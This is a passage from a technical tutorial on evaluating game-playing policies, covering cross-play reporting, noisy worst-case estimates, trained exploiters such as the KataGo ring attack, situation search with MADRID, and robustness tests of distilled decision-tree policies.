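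The comparison leaves out the games between the two policies, which Fictitious won 83–17. A report should give both the result of the direct match and the results against the other opponents, since they measure different things.

A paired comparison can share chance events as well as opponents. In the poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play every sequence of 100 deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped, so that both models got the same good and bad hands. This removes much of the luck, but not all, because the betting soon differs between the two runs.

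### Noisy worst cases

A measured worst case tends to be too low. Each measured score is the true score plus some error, and the lowest score is more likely to come from an opponent whose error was negative. Suppose a policy's true score is zero against every one of 43 opponents and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The lowest of the 43 measurements will be about −2.2 points on average.

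In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, a player that throws uniformly at random can't be exploited, yet Lanctot and colleagues report a within-population exploitability of 9.31 points a match for it. They attribute this to taking the maximum over noisy estimates and to the deterministic way computers generate random numbers. The first could account for most of the figure. A match of 1,000 random throws has a standard deviation of about 26 points, and the team averaged the scores over 50 evaluations. If each evaluation was one match, the standard error is 3.7 points, and the largest of 43 such errors should be about 8 points. RandBot, which also plays at random, played 1,000 matches against each bot and had an exploitability of only 1.2.

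More games per opponent therefore help here, although they don't help with the spread between opponents. A remedy that needs fewer games is to split them into two batches. The developer uses the first batch to find the opponent against which the policy scores lowest, then plays the second batch against that opponent and reports only the new result. This score is an unbiased estimate for that opponent, but it may slightly overstate the worst-case score if the first batch identified the wrong one. Policies that played different numbers of games shouldn't be compared on their raw minimum, since the one with fewer games will tend to look worse.

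### What to report

Researchers should present the full cross-play table first, with the number of games in each cell, because readers can calculate any other summary from it. They should report the average with its weights and the reason for choosing them. For the worst case, they should name the opponent responsible and measure the score again in new games.

A low quantile, such as the tenth percentile, is also useful in larger suites. The policy scores below the tenth percentile against only a tenth of the opponents, so with 43 bots that value is near the fourth or fifth lowest score. RussRocker4's worst case comes from a single bot, and the tenth percentile would show whether that bot is an exception. With five opponents, the tenth percentile is hardly different from the minimum.

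The developer should state whether an interval applies only to the opponents in the suite or also to new ones. For the opponents in the suite, the developer resamples only the games. To cover new opponents, the developer draws m opponents from the suite with replacement, draws games for each, recalculates the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these averages. If opponents come in families, the developer should draw whole families rather than individual opponents. With only a handful of families, even this interval is likely to be too narrow.

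Finally, the developer should leave out each opponent in turn and recalculate. For X and Y:

| Left out | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 7.0 | 2.0 |

X's lead depends on A, and a reader who doubts that A is realistic should prefer Y. Cloned's lead over Fictitious is more stable, staying between 6 and 16 points whichever of the nine opponents is removed. In the poker tournament, Grok 4 came third on average winnings but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high average to large margins in favourable matches. Its most one-sided pairing was against GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player, so it would be useful to know its rank without that opponent. If a suite contains several closely related opponents, removing them one at a time can hide their influence,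 so the developer should remove the whole group at once.

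## Searching for the opponent a policy handles worst

A developer can search for harmful opponents missing from the suite by training an opponent solely to beat the tested policy. Researchers call this opponent an exploiter or an adversarial policy. Leaving opponents out one at a time shows how much a result depends on the suite, but not how the policy would do against opponents the suite lacks.

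### Training an exploiter

The developer freezes the tested policy π and puts a learning agent in the opponent's seat. The formula from the first section still applies, with the roles reversed. If the exploiter takes action b in state s, the probability of the next state s′ is

P(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Training the exploiter is an ordinary single-agent learning problem because π and the rules T stay fixed, and the best solution is a best response to π. The same procedure works whether π is a neural network, a decision tree or a short program. In a mixed game such as the chase, the developer must also choose whether to reward the exploiter for its own score or for lowering the tested policy's score.

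Training rarely finds the true best response, so the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. If e is the trained exploiter, then U(π, e) can't be below the lowest score that any opponent could inflict, and therefore

v − U(π, e) ≤ v − min over all σ of U(π, σ) = E(π)

Policy X from the earlier example has an exploitability of 20 in a game of value 0. An exploiter that holds X to −12 proves that its exploitability is at least 12. An exploiter that holds X to −3 proves only that it is at least 3, which is less than the developer already knew, because opponent C held X to −4. (As with any measured worst case, the developer should measure the chosen exploiter again in new games.)

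A successful search is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. An exploiter that wins proves that the policy has a weakness, and anyone with a copy can replay the games. If the search fails, the policy may have no serious weakness, or the search may have been too short or badly set up.

### Exact and learned best responses

In small games, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, so no search is needed. Li and colleagues calculated best responses to the search algorithms that their language models had written. They used three games, whose sizes can be compared by counting information states, where an information state is everything a player knows when making a decision. Kuhn poker has 12 information states, a larger toy version called Leduc poker has 936, and Liar's Dice with one die per player has 24,576.

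The team first turned each agent into a table by running its search 20 times at every information state and recording how often it favoured each action. They then wrote the exploiter's policy in terms of sequences, the chains of actions that one player can take from the start of the game. With the other player fixed, the exploiter's expected score is a weighted sum of the probabilities of its sequences, so linear programming finds the exact maximum against the table. The table only approximates the agent's true probabilities, because it uses 20 runs per state.

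In Leduc poker, random play had an exploitability of 2.37, a standard tree search 1.52, and the new search algorithm 0.95. An equilibrium-finding algorithm stopped after 100 iterations reached 0.10. The team also used the exact calculation to test a component that guesses hidden cards from the opponent's actions. Adding it to the best version raised exploitability in Leduc from 0.91 to 1.21, which the team attributes to a worst-case opponent's ability to deceive it. But the average increase across all Leduc settings was only 0.06, so the effect may be small.

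In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained exploiters in games where they also knew the tested policy's exact exploitability. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a tree search that uses the tested policy to predict its replies. A2C in the table is a standard learning algorithm.

| Game | Tested policy | Exact value | Found by the exploiter | Share found |
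|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| No-limit poker, few bet sizes | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
| No-limit poker, few bet sizes | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

These values are the sum of the exploitability in both seats, whereas Li and colleagues average the two. Half of 4.74 is 2.37, so the two papers' figures for random play in Leduc match.

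The learned exploiter missed almost a third of the exploitability of the policy that always calls. An older search method designed for poker found 99% of that policy's exploitability but only 65% of the random policy's, where the learned exploiter did much better. A developer who has the resources to run two search methods should therefore use both and report the larger result.

An exploiter also reveals more of a policy's weaknesses than a strong opponent does. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium policy, which isn't built to exploit mistakes, won only 30% of the possible reward against A2C.

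Where exact calculation is possible, it is also much faster. In Leduc, Timbers and colleagues needed 30 microseconds for the exact answer and 150 seconds, about five million times as long, for the learned one. But the exact method has to cover the whole game, which is impractical for full two-player no-limit poker, with its roughly 10^160 decision points.

### Why a search fails

A failed search for an exploiter can be weak evidence that a policy is robust, as the same team's chess experiment shows. They trained an agent in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, and then trained exploiters against copies saved at different stages. An exploiter beat the copy saved after 50,000 training batches, but none beat those saved after 100,000 or more. Yet the agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, even using search over moves, so better opponents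 existed and the training had failed to produce one. Timbers and colleagues think that the failed exploiters, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

The exploiter's starting point therefore matters. Angliss and colleagues started their Pokémon exploiters from the network that imitates human players, because a randomly initialized network can struggle for the same reason. Another solution is to train the exploiter against weaker copies of the tested policy first, then against stronger ones as it improves. Different starting points can also reveal different weaknesses, so a developer should try several.

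The search also depends on the exploiter's access to the policy. An exploiter that can query the policy's network on any position can predict its replies, while one that only plays matches has to infer them from experience.

The third factor is compute, and the amount needed to exploit a policy is itself a useful result. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first program's weakness is much harder to find. A report should therefore give the exploiter's score at several amounts of training, along with the kind of access it had and the number of separate attempts.

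### An exploiter for a superhuman Go program

In early work on adversarial policies, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had been trained by self-play in zero-sum games. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), an adversary in these games can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. The robots played below human level, however, so they might have been vulnerable simply because they weren't very good.

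The 2023 study tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers per move.

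Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a randomly initialised exploiter against it. The exploiter could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters. It used that network in its tree search to predict KataGo's moves, and it learned only from its own side of each game. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones as it started to win, and then against KataGo with more search.

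Their first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the exploiter lost all 1,000 of its next games.

The researchers repeated the search against the patched program and found a second, quite different weakness. The new exploiter gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training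 the exploiter took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The exploiter still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo beats professionals but loses to the exploiter, which loses to human amateurs. This cycle is the evidence that the exploiter wins through a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being the stronger player. Testing KataGo only against increasingly strong opponents could easily have missed that weakness.

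Without further training, the exploiter won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the attack on several more programs. So a program can have the weakness even if an exploiter trained against a different program rarely beats it.

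### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original exploiter then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version searching only 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, the exploiter won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

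Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new exploiters against each finished defence.

| Defence | Visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
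| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The two December 2023 rows come from different exploiters, as do the two nine-round rows. The 91% came from a new attack that didn't use a ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The team found this attack by starting from an early version of the original exploiter, which had not yet learned to attack rings. The ring-based exploiters in the other two practice-position rows started from a version that had. But the exploiter that won 81% against the nine-round defence also started from the early version, and it still learned to attack rings.

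The nine-round defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier exploiter in most games, usually more than 95% of them. But the final exploiter, trained with 26% as much compute as the final KataGo, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate exploiter that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, and used less than 5% as much compute as the final KataGo, won 81% at 512 visits.

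In the third defence, the team changed the type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained exploiter still beat it with a ring, so the architecture was evidently not the sole cause. The team now suspects self-play, because a program that plays only against its equal may never have to learn to evaluate such rings.

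These defences did make attacks harder. The exploiter that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training no longer helped. The results cover KataGo networks up to May 2024, so they don't show how hard current versions are to exploit.

Old exploiters are a poor test of a new defence. Once a policy has trained against an exploiter, that exploiter is no longer a held-out opponent, and a high score against it may mean only that the policy has learned to counter that particular attack. In Go, almost all the new attacks were variations on the ring. Amateurs can see how to defend against each one, but KataGo's training on some variations didn't carry over to others.

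### Exploiters in Pokémon

Angliss and colleagues ran a similar test on their Pokémon agents. They trained exploiters against the agent with the highest Elo rating from each of four groups, which had trained with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams of Pokémon. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of games against all four agents.

The single-team agent is the one called "Cloned" in the earlier cross-play results. Its worst result there was 17 wins in 100 games against Fictitious, but its true worst case, found with the exploiter, is close to zero wins. For agents that use several teams, the measure uses the pairing of teams most favourable to the exploiter, so the result may not hold for other pairings.

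A 100% win rate also can't distinguish between the four agents. Comparing how much training it takes to reach, say, 80% against each would show whether some were harder to exploit than others.

### Searching for situations

An exploiter has to steer a match into a bad position before taking advantage of it, but a developer can search for bad positions directly. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called MADRID in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They applied it to TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football that had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

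A situation in MADRID is a list of coordinates for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The method keeps an archive, which is a grid of the worst situations found so far. One side of the grid divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. The other lists 51 reference policies, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. The archive therefore has room for 160 × 51 = 8,160 situations. The search proceeds as follows:

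1. Place the players and the ball at random, and use the results to fill some of the cells.
2. Pick a stored situation together with its reference policy.
3. Move the players and the ball slightly by adding random noise to their coordinates.
4. Let the reference policy play the new situation against TiZero, then let TiZero play the same side against itself. A run lasts at most 128 steps and scores +1 for a goal, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 otherwise.
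5. Subtract TiZero's average score from the reference policy's. The difference is the estimated regret.
6. Find the cell for the ball's new position and that reference policy. Store the new situation there if the cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.
7. Return to step 2.

Suppose the reference policy scores in three of four runs and nobody scores in the other, for an average of 0.75. TiZero scores in one run, concedes in another, and neither side scores in the other two, for an average of 0. The estimated regret is the difference, 0.75. Apart from noise, this is a lower bound on the true regret, as it would be with any reference policy. The reference policy only has to handle this one situation better than TiZero does, so it needn't be strong overall.

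Keeping the best result in every cell prevents the search from returning thousands of versions of one mistake. Samvelyan and colleagues found situations where TiZero was ineffective near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule or scored own goals. A list like this is more useful to a developer than a single exploitability figure.

But the archive will also collect lucky results. The team averaged four runs for each policy. If each run gives +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, the averages of two equally good policies will differ by 0.5 or more fairly often, because the standard error of the difference is 0.5. The archive keeps the largest differences, so developers should replay them in new runs before trusting the regret scores.

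TiZero is always the opponent in these experiments. MADRID therefore reveals bad decisions in unusual positions, but not how TiZero would cope with an opponent that plays differently. These positions might also never arise in a real match. An exploiter that starts from a normal kick-off would show whether an opponent can create them.

### Open play against people

Releasing a policy to the public is another kind of search, because many people try different approaches and some keep playing until they find one that works. Angliss and colleagues saw this on a small scale when Cloned played people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But Angliss and colleagues report that strong players can adapt and beat it after enough matches in a row.

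An overall win rate can hide a weakness that only one opponent has found. Suppose 1,000 people play seven matches each against a policy. One of them loses the first two, finds a weakness and wins the other five, while everyone else loses every match. The policy's win rate is 99.93%, but it would probably lose an eighth match against that player. Developers should therefore look at each person's results in order, and invite anyone who wins repeatedly to keep playing.

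Public play can miss a serious weakness for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before their exploiters did. Most of them used it to practise or analyse games and had little reason to try moves that would fail against a human.

People were much better at extending the attack once they knew about it. Online players found new arrangements of the ring, which KataGo's developer added to its practice positions. It therefore makes sense to let a trained exploiter find the first weakness, then give its games to people and ask them to find more.

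### Are exploiters realistic?

One objection is that no real opponent would behave like an exploiter. The Go exploiter needed unlimited queries to a frozen copy of KataGo and 2,223 GPU-days of computing, and it loses to amateurs. A policy that will only meet ordinary players may never encounter anything like it.

Some exploits also depend on a scoring technicality. KataGo passed early and lost under the computer scoring rules, but human players would normally have removed its opponent's dead stones and given KataGo the win. Timbers and colleagues found a similar exploit in their own Go agent.

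The ring attack is harder to dismiss because it uses only legal moves and wins under normal conditions, and people can carry it out without a computer. The effort needed to find it isn't much protection, because once one person finds it, everyone else can copy it.

Whether an exploit matters depends on which opponents the policy will face. If they would gain from beating it and can practise against a copy, the unrestricted exploiter is the right test. Otherwise, the developer can limit the exploiter to what real opponents could do, for example by allowing only a few hundred practice matches or by penalising moves that no person would make. The result is a lower bound for that kind of opponent only.

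### Training against varied opponents

Another reply is that self-play is the real problem, and that policies trained against more varied opponents would be harder to exploit. Both Go studies name population methods such as PSRO as promising alternatives, though Wang and colleagues expect them to need more compute.

The Pokémon results are some evidence against this. The four exploited agents all started by imitating human players but then trained differently. The highest-rated agents with 1 and 30 teams used fictitious self-play, the one with 3 teams used plain self-play, and the one with 10 teams trained against an equilibrium mixture of its past copies, as in PSRO. The exploiters beat all four. However, each population contained only copies of a single learner, so the experiment doesn't show what a population of learners with independent origins would achieve.

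In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) deliberately vary the opponents. They study a cooperative team in which an attacker may take control of one member. They argue that training against only the most harmful attacker can leave the team badly prepared for an attacker with a different aim, or for a member that is merely faulty.

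Their method sorts attackers by the damage they do to a fixed reference team. If that team normally scores V_max, scores V_min under the worst possible attack and scores V under a given attack, the severity of the attack is

η = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

Suppose V_max is 100 and V_min is 20. An attack that reduces the score to 60 has a severity of 40/80 = 0.5. If severity is divided into four classes of equal width, this attack belongs to class 2, which covers severities above 0.25 and up to 0.5. For each class, the method trains the attacker that most harms the current team while staying within the class. The team trains against all these attackers and has to infer from their behaviour which one it is facing.

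The classes limit how much a team can lose by preparing for the worst attack in each. The reference team scores at least 60 against anything in class 2, so a team trained for the worst attack in that class can guarantee at least 60 as well. No team can score more than 100, so its regret is at most 40. With K classes, the limit for class k is

regret ≤ (k / K) · (V_max − V_min)

For mild attacks, this improves on preparing for a single worst case, where the limit would be 80, but for the most severe class the limit is still 80. The limit applies to a team that knows which class of attack it faces, whereas the trained team has to work out the class during play.

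Kazari and Dán report that, against attackers not seen in training, their teams outperformed teams trained with earlier robust-training methods on several benchmarks. Those attackers were compromised teammates, so the result is only indirect evidence about robustness to opposing players. In Go, a policy trained through nine rounds of attack did well against attackers it had trained against, and its remaining weakness appeared only when researchers trained a new exploiter against the finished policy.

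## Tests of interpretable policies against varied opponents

The exploiters in Go and Pokémon beat neural networks. The same search for exploiters works on decision trees and programs, but the studies below mostly test interpretable policies against small sets of opponents. Many of these opponents come from the same training run as the tested policy, so readers need to know which opponents were used to make the policy before they can interpret the results.

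### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Like a network cloned from human play, a tree fitted only to recordings of the expert's games may, after one mistake, reach situations for which it has no examples.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER in 2018 to avoid this. They let the tree play, then look up what the expert would have done in each situation the tree reached. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, divide each round into four steps:

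1. Play a number of episodes with the latest tree. (In the first round, the expert plays.)
2. Draw a training sample from all the situations collected so far, favouring those where a wrong action is costly.
3. Label each situation in the sample with the expert's action.
4. Fit a new tree to the labelled sample.

After the last round, VIPER plays further episodes with the trees from all rounds and keeps the best one.

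The weight of a situation s in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a once and following the expert afterwards, and V(s) is the return from following the expert throughout. When a predator is next to a prey, the expert's action might be worth 10 and the worst action 2, which gives a weight of 8. In the open field, the expert's action might be worth 5 and the worst 4.5, for a weight of 0.5. The first situation is then 16 times as likely to enter the sample. A small tree has few leaves, and this weighting directs them to the states where a wrong action can lose the most return.

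### The opponents behind the examples

With several agents, someone has to decide how the others behave while the tree plays. Milani and colleagues proposed two answers.

IVIPER trains each agent's tree separately. All the agent's teammates and opponents follow their neural expert policies, both while the tree plays and when IVIPER picks the best tree at the end. Each tree therefore learns to work with experts, although its teammates may also be trees when it is deployed.

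MAVIPER trains the trees together. In its basic version, for cooperative games, every agent plays its latest tree in the practice episodes. MAVIPER grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts which of the finished trees will match the expert in each example, and discards the example if it expects more than one to fail. With three agents, it keeps an example only if it expects at least two trees to match the expert, because one correct move achieves little when the teammates' moves are wrong. In mixed games, MAVIPER coordinates only the members of one team. The paper doesn't specify whether the opposing team in the practice episodes uses experts or trees.

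The two methods also weight situations differently. IVIPER calculates how much a wrong action would lose if everyone else played the expert's action. In a mixed game, MAVIPER instead averages over the actions that opponents might take. This is the only step in either method that allows for an opponent who plays differently from the expert, and it covers only the opponent's current action, because the Q-values are still based on everyone following the expert policies from the next step onwards. The label is also still the expert's action, so the tree has no example of a different action that a new opponent might call for.

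Distillation can therefore narrow a policy's experience twice. The expert trains against one set of opponents, and the tree then learns from situations that those opponents, or trees that copy them, helped create.

### Why a small tree may be easy to exploit

A predator in the chase game observes 22 numbers. A tree of depth four contains at most 15 conditions and checks at most four of them before each move. Most of the observations are only signs, such as left or right, so each condition usually yields one yes or no. The tree sorts all the situations in the game into at most 16 groups. If an opponent changes the situation but not its group, the tree's action stays the same.

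An opponent that knows the tree can use this. The invented tree in the first section moves the predator up whenever prey 1 is above and to the right of it. Prey 1 can keep moving up, and the predator will follow without closing the horizontal distance, at least until the prey reaches the edge of the field.

Trees of this kind are also deterministic, because each leaf holds a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, a deterministic policy without memory always plays the same throw. More generally, anyone with a copy of a deterministic policy and access to the same observations can predict its next move. Neural policies can be deterministic too, and a tree's leaves could hold probabilities instead of single actions.

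Ignoring most of the observation can even be an advantage. An opponent can't manipulate a policy through a feature the policy doesn't use, and playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which uses no observations, has zero exploitability. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether small trees are easier to exploit than the networks they copy. One could train exploiters against a tree and against its expert, using the same amount of compute for each, and compare the results.

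### Trees in the chase game

Milani and colleagues tested depth-four trees against five kinds of opponent: MAVIPER trees, IVIPER trees, "imitation" trees, "fitted-Q" trees and the neural policy, trained with the MADDPG algorithm. They fitted the imitation trees to recordings of the expert without VIPER's loop. The fitted-Q trees estimate the value of each action without copying the expert. The table gives the average number of touches per episode, where higher is better for predators and lower is better for prey.

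| Predators | MAVIPER prey | IVIPER prey | Imitation prey | Fitted-Q prey | Neural prey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAVIPER** | 2.28 | 3.49 | 2.41 | 3.01 | 1.37 | 2.51 |
| **IVIPER** | 1.95 | 2.46 | 2.17 | 2.44 | 0.88 | 1.98 |
| **Imitation** | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.40 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| **Fitted-Q** | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| **Neural** | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 | 4.98 | 2.54 | 3.90 |
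| **Average** | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 2.40 | 1.11 | |

MAVIPER predators average 2.51 touches, more than any other tree predators. Against the neural prey they get only 1.37, while the neural predators get 2.54, so the trees reach 54% of the neural experts' score. The paper's main claim, that trees reach at least 75% of expert performance in most settings, comes from an easier test in which one agent at a time uses a depth-six tree and all the others are experts.

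Every kind of predator scores lowest against the neural prey, so part of MAVIPER's low score there reflects the prey's strength. Relative to the neural predators, MAVIPER predators are weakest against the imitation prey, where they fall 3.41 touches short, compared with 1.17 against the neural prey. The imitation prey evidently makes mistakes that the neural predators exploit and MAVIPER's trees don't. A report that gave only the worst-case score would lead the developer to focus on the neural prey, where the gap is smaller.

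The paper's summary gives MAVIPER an average of 2.51 touches with a standard deviation of 0.72, which is the spread of its scores against the five prey. Milani and colleagues attribute the large deviations in this game to its complexity, but much of this spread comes from the prey's differing strength. Comparing MAVIPER with IVIPER against each prey separately removes that source of variation. MAVIPER leads against every prey, by between 0.24 and 1.03 touches and by 0.53 on average. If the five prey were a random sample of possible opponents, the 95% interval for the average lead would be about 0.15 to 0.91.

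The five prey are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The MAVIPER, IVIPER and imitation prey all copy the neural expert, which means four of the five columns, including the expert's own, reflect one style of play. Milani and colleagues repeated each tree-learning method with ten random seeds, but all the runs copied the same expert. The suite contains no prey that circles an obstacle or lures the predators apart, unless the expert learned to do so.

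The result for the prey is much less certain. MAVIPER prey suffer 1.76 touches on average and imitation prey 2.36, but almost all of this difference comes from the neural predators, which touch the imitation prey 5.82 times and the MAVIPER prey 2.78 times. Without these predators, both kinds of prey average 1.50 touches. The paired interval for MAVIPER's advantage runs from about −1.1 to +2.3 touches.

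Milani and colleagues describe the imitation prey as robust and attribute this to prey needing little coordination. That fits the results against the four tree predators but not the neural ones, which they left out when marking the best result in each row and column. The MAVIPER prey is a much better choice for a developer who expects skilled predators, but there is no reason to prefer either prey against weak ones.

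### A score the adversary can hardly affect

The second test uses a game called physical deception. Two defenders know which of two targets is real, but the one adversary doesn't. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once at any point in the episode. The adversary succeeds if it reaches the real target at any point. Each cell below gives the defenders' success rate followed by the adversary's, in per cent.

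| Adversary | MAVIPER defenders | IVIPER defenders | Imitation defenders | Fitted-Q defenders | Neural defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAVIPER** | 76 / 42 | 33 / 45 | 23 / 45 | 1 / 37 | 93 / 40 |
| **IVIPER** | 78 / 39 | 32 / 45 | 23 / 40 | 0 / 38 | 92 / 43 |
| **Imitation** | 79 / 40 | 34 / 42 | 26 / 46 | 1 / 38 | 92 / 46 |
| **Fitted-Q** | 77 / 7 | 33 / 6 | 19 / 7 | 0 / 8 | 79 / 8 |
| **Neural** | 76 / 71 | 32 / 77 | 26 / 77 | 0 / 58 | 90 / 62 |
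| **Average** | 77 / 40 | 33 / 43 | 23 / 43 | 0 / 36 | 89 / 40 |

MAVIPER defenders succeed in 76% to 79% of episodes against every adversary, and Milani and colleagues conclude that they perform well against various adversaries. However, the IVIPER defenders' success rate also varies little, from 32% to 34%. Because both good and bad defenders score about the same whichever adversary they face, the adversary probably has little influence on the score.

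The success rule points the same way. Both sides can succeed in one episode. Against the neural adversary, the two rates for MAVIPER add up to 147%, so both sides must have succeeded in at least 47% of episodes. The defenders had covered both targets at some moment, and the adversary reached the real one anyway. (The neural defenders' rate does drop to 79% against the fitted-Q adversary, perhaps because they respond to where the adversary goes.)

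The adversary's success rate is a better measure of protection, and it gives a different ranking. It varies from 7% to 71% against the MAVIPER defenders. On average, MAVIPER and neural defenders both hold adversaries to 40%. The fitted-Q defenders, who almost never cover both targets, hold them to 36%, the lowest figure in the table, possibly because they reveal less about which target is real. The table does show that MAVIPER's trees coordinate far better than the other trees. Milani and colleagues found a plausible reason in the trees' structure. One MAVIPER defender usually attends to one target and its partner to the other, while both IVIPER defenders attend mostly to the real target.

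### The exploitability test and its baseline

The same study includes a search for harmful opponents, again in physical deception. The team froze the trees on one side and trained a neural policy for the other side with MADDPG until it stopped improving. If Z is the tested team, e the exploiter, b a baseline opponent and U_opp the opponent's score, then

exploitability(Z) = U_opp(Z, e) − U_opp(Z, b)

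On this measure, MAVIPER defenders were the least exploitable of the tree defenders at all three depths tested. Among the adversaries, imitation trees did best. MAVIPER and IVIPER adversaries did about equally well, as expected, because the two methods are the same when a team has only one member.

The result depends on the baseline b, and the paper doesn't specify which opponent was used for it. Suppose exploiters reach the real target in 75% of episodes against MAVIPER defenders and 70% against fitted-Q defenders. With the neural adversary as the baseline, exploitability is 75 − 71 = 4 points for MAVIPER and 70 − 58 = 12 for fitted-Q. With the MAVIPER adversary as the baseline, it is 75 − 42 = 33 and 70 − 37 = 33. MAVIPER looks a third as exploitable as fitted-Q under the first baseline and equally exploitable under the second, even though the exploiter succeeds more often against MAVIPER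 in both cases. A developer who wants to know how much damage an opponent can do should report the exploiter's own score rather than the difference.

The published comparison covers only trees. It therefore leaves open whether distillation made the defenders easier to exploit than their neural expert.

### HYDRAVIPER

Chen and colleagues developed HYDRAVIPER mainly to make this kind of distillation faster. It chooses training examples by their value to the whole team, collects new episodes only when needed, and spends most of its final test episodes on the most promising trees. In physical deception, its defenders received an average reward of 7.72, compared with 7.74 for MAVIPER and 8.19 for the neural experts. Training took about a tenth as long as it did for MAVIPER.

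Chen and colleagues trained the tree defenders against a neural adversary and report no results against any other kind. Several design choices tie the trees more closely to that adversary. When weighting a situation, MAVIPER averages over the opponents' possible actions, while HYDRAVIPER assumes they take the expert's action. If the defenders' actions make no difference against the expert adversary in some situation, that situation gets zero weight, and Chen and colleagues prove that its weight stays zero in every later round. The trees then never train on that situation, even if the defenders' choice would matter against a different adversary. HYDRAVIPER also picks the best of 100 rounds of trees by their scores against expert opponents. These choices don't undermine the speed result, but they make a test against other adversaries more necessary.

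MAVIPER's lead over IVIPER is much smaller when measured by reward, which depends partly on how the adversary does, than by the success rates in the earlier study. MAVIPER defenders earned 7.74 and IVIPER defenders 6.94, and the two 95% intervals overlap. The earlier success rates were 77% for MAVIPER and 33% for IVIPER.

### Choosing opponents for a program search

A learning algorithm can improve a network through many tiny adjustments, but a readable program can only be changed in discrete steps. In *Choosing Well Your Opponents*, Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023) searched for programs by hill climbing, which replaces a random part of the program and keeps the change if the score rises. If the program is scored against a single opponent and loses badly, nearly all its small variations lose badly too, so their scores give the search no guidance.

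Local Learner selects the opponents for each round of search. In the game used to explain it, rangers must defend every gate of a park that poachers attack. Suppose the population contains poachers who attack gates 1, 2 and 3 and others who attack gates 1, 2 and 5. PSRO's usual equilibrium mixture may put all its weight on the second group, and the next ranger program can then leave gate 3 open. Local Learner keeps both groups, because it drops an opponent only if the others can beat every program from the search that this opponent can beat.

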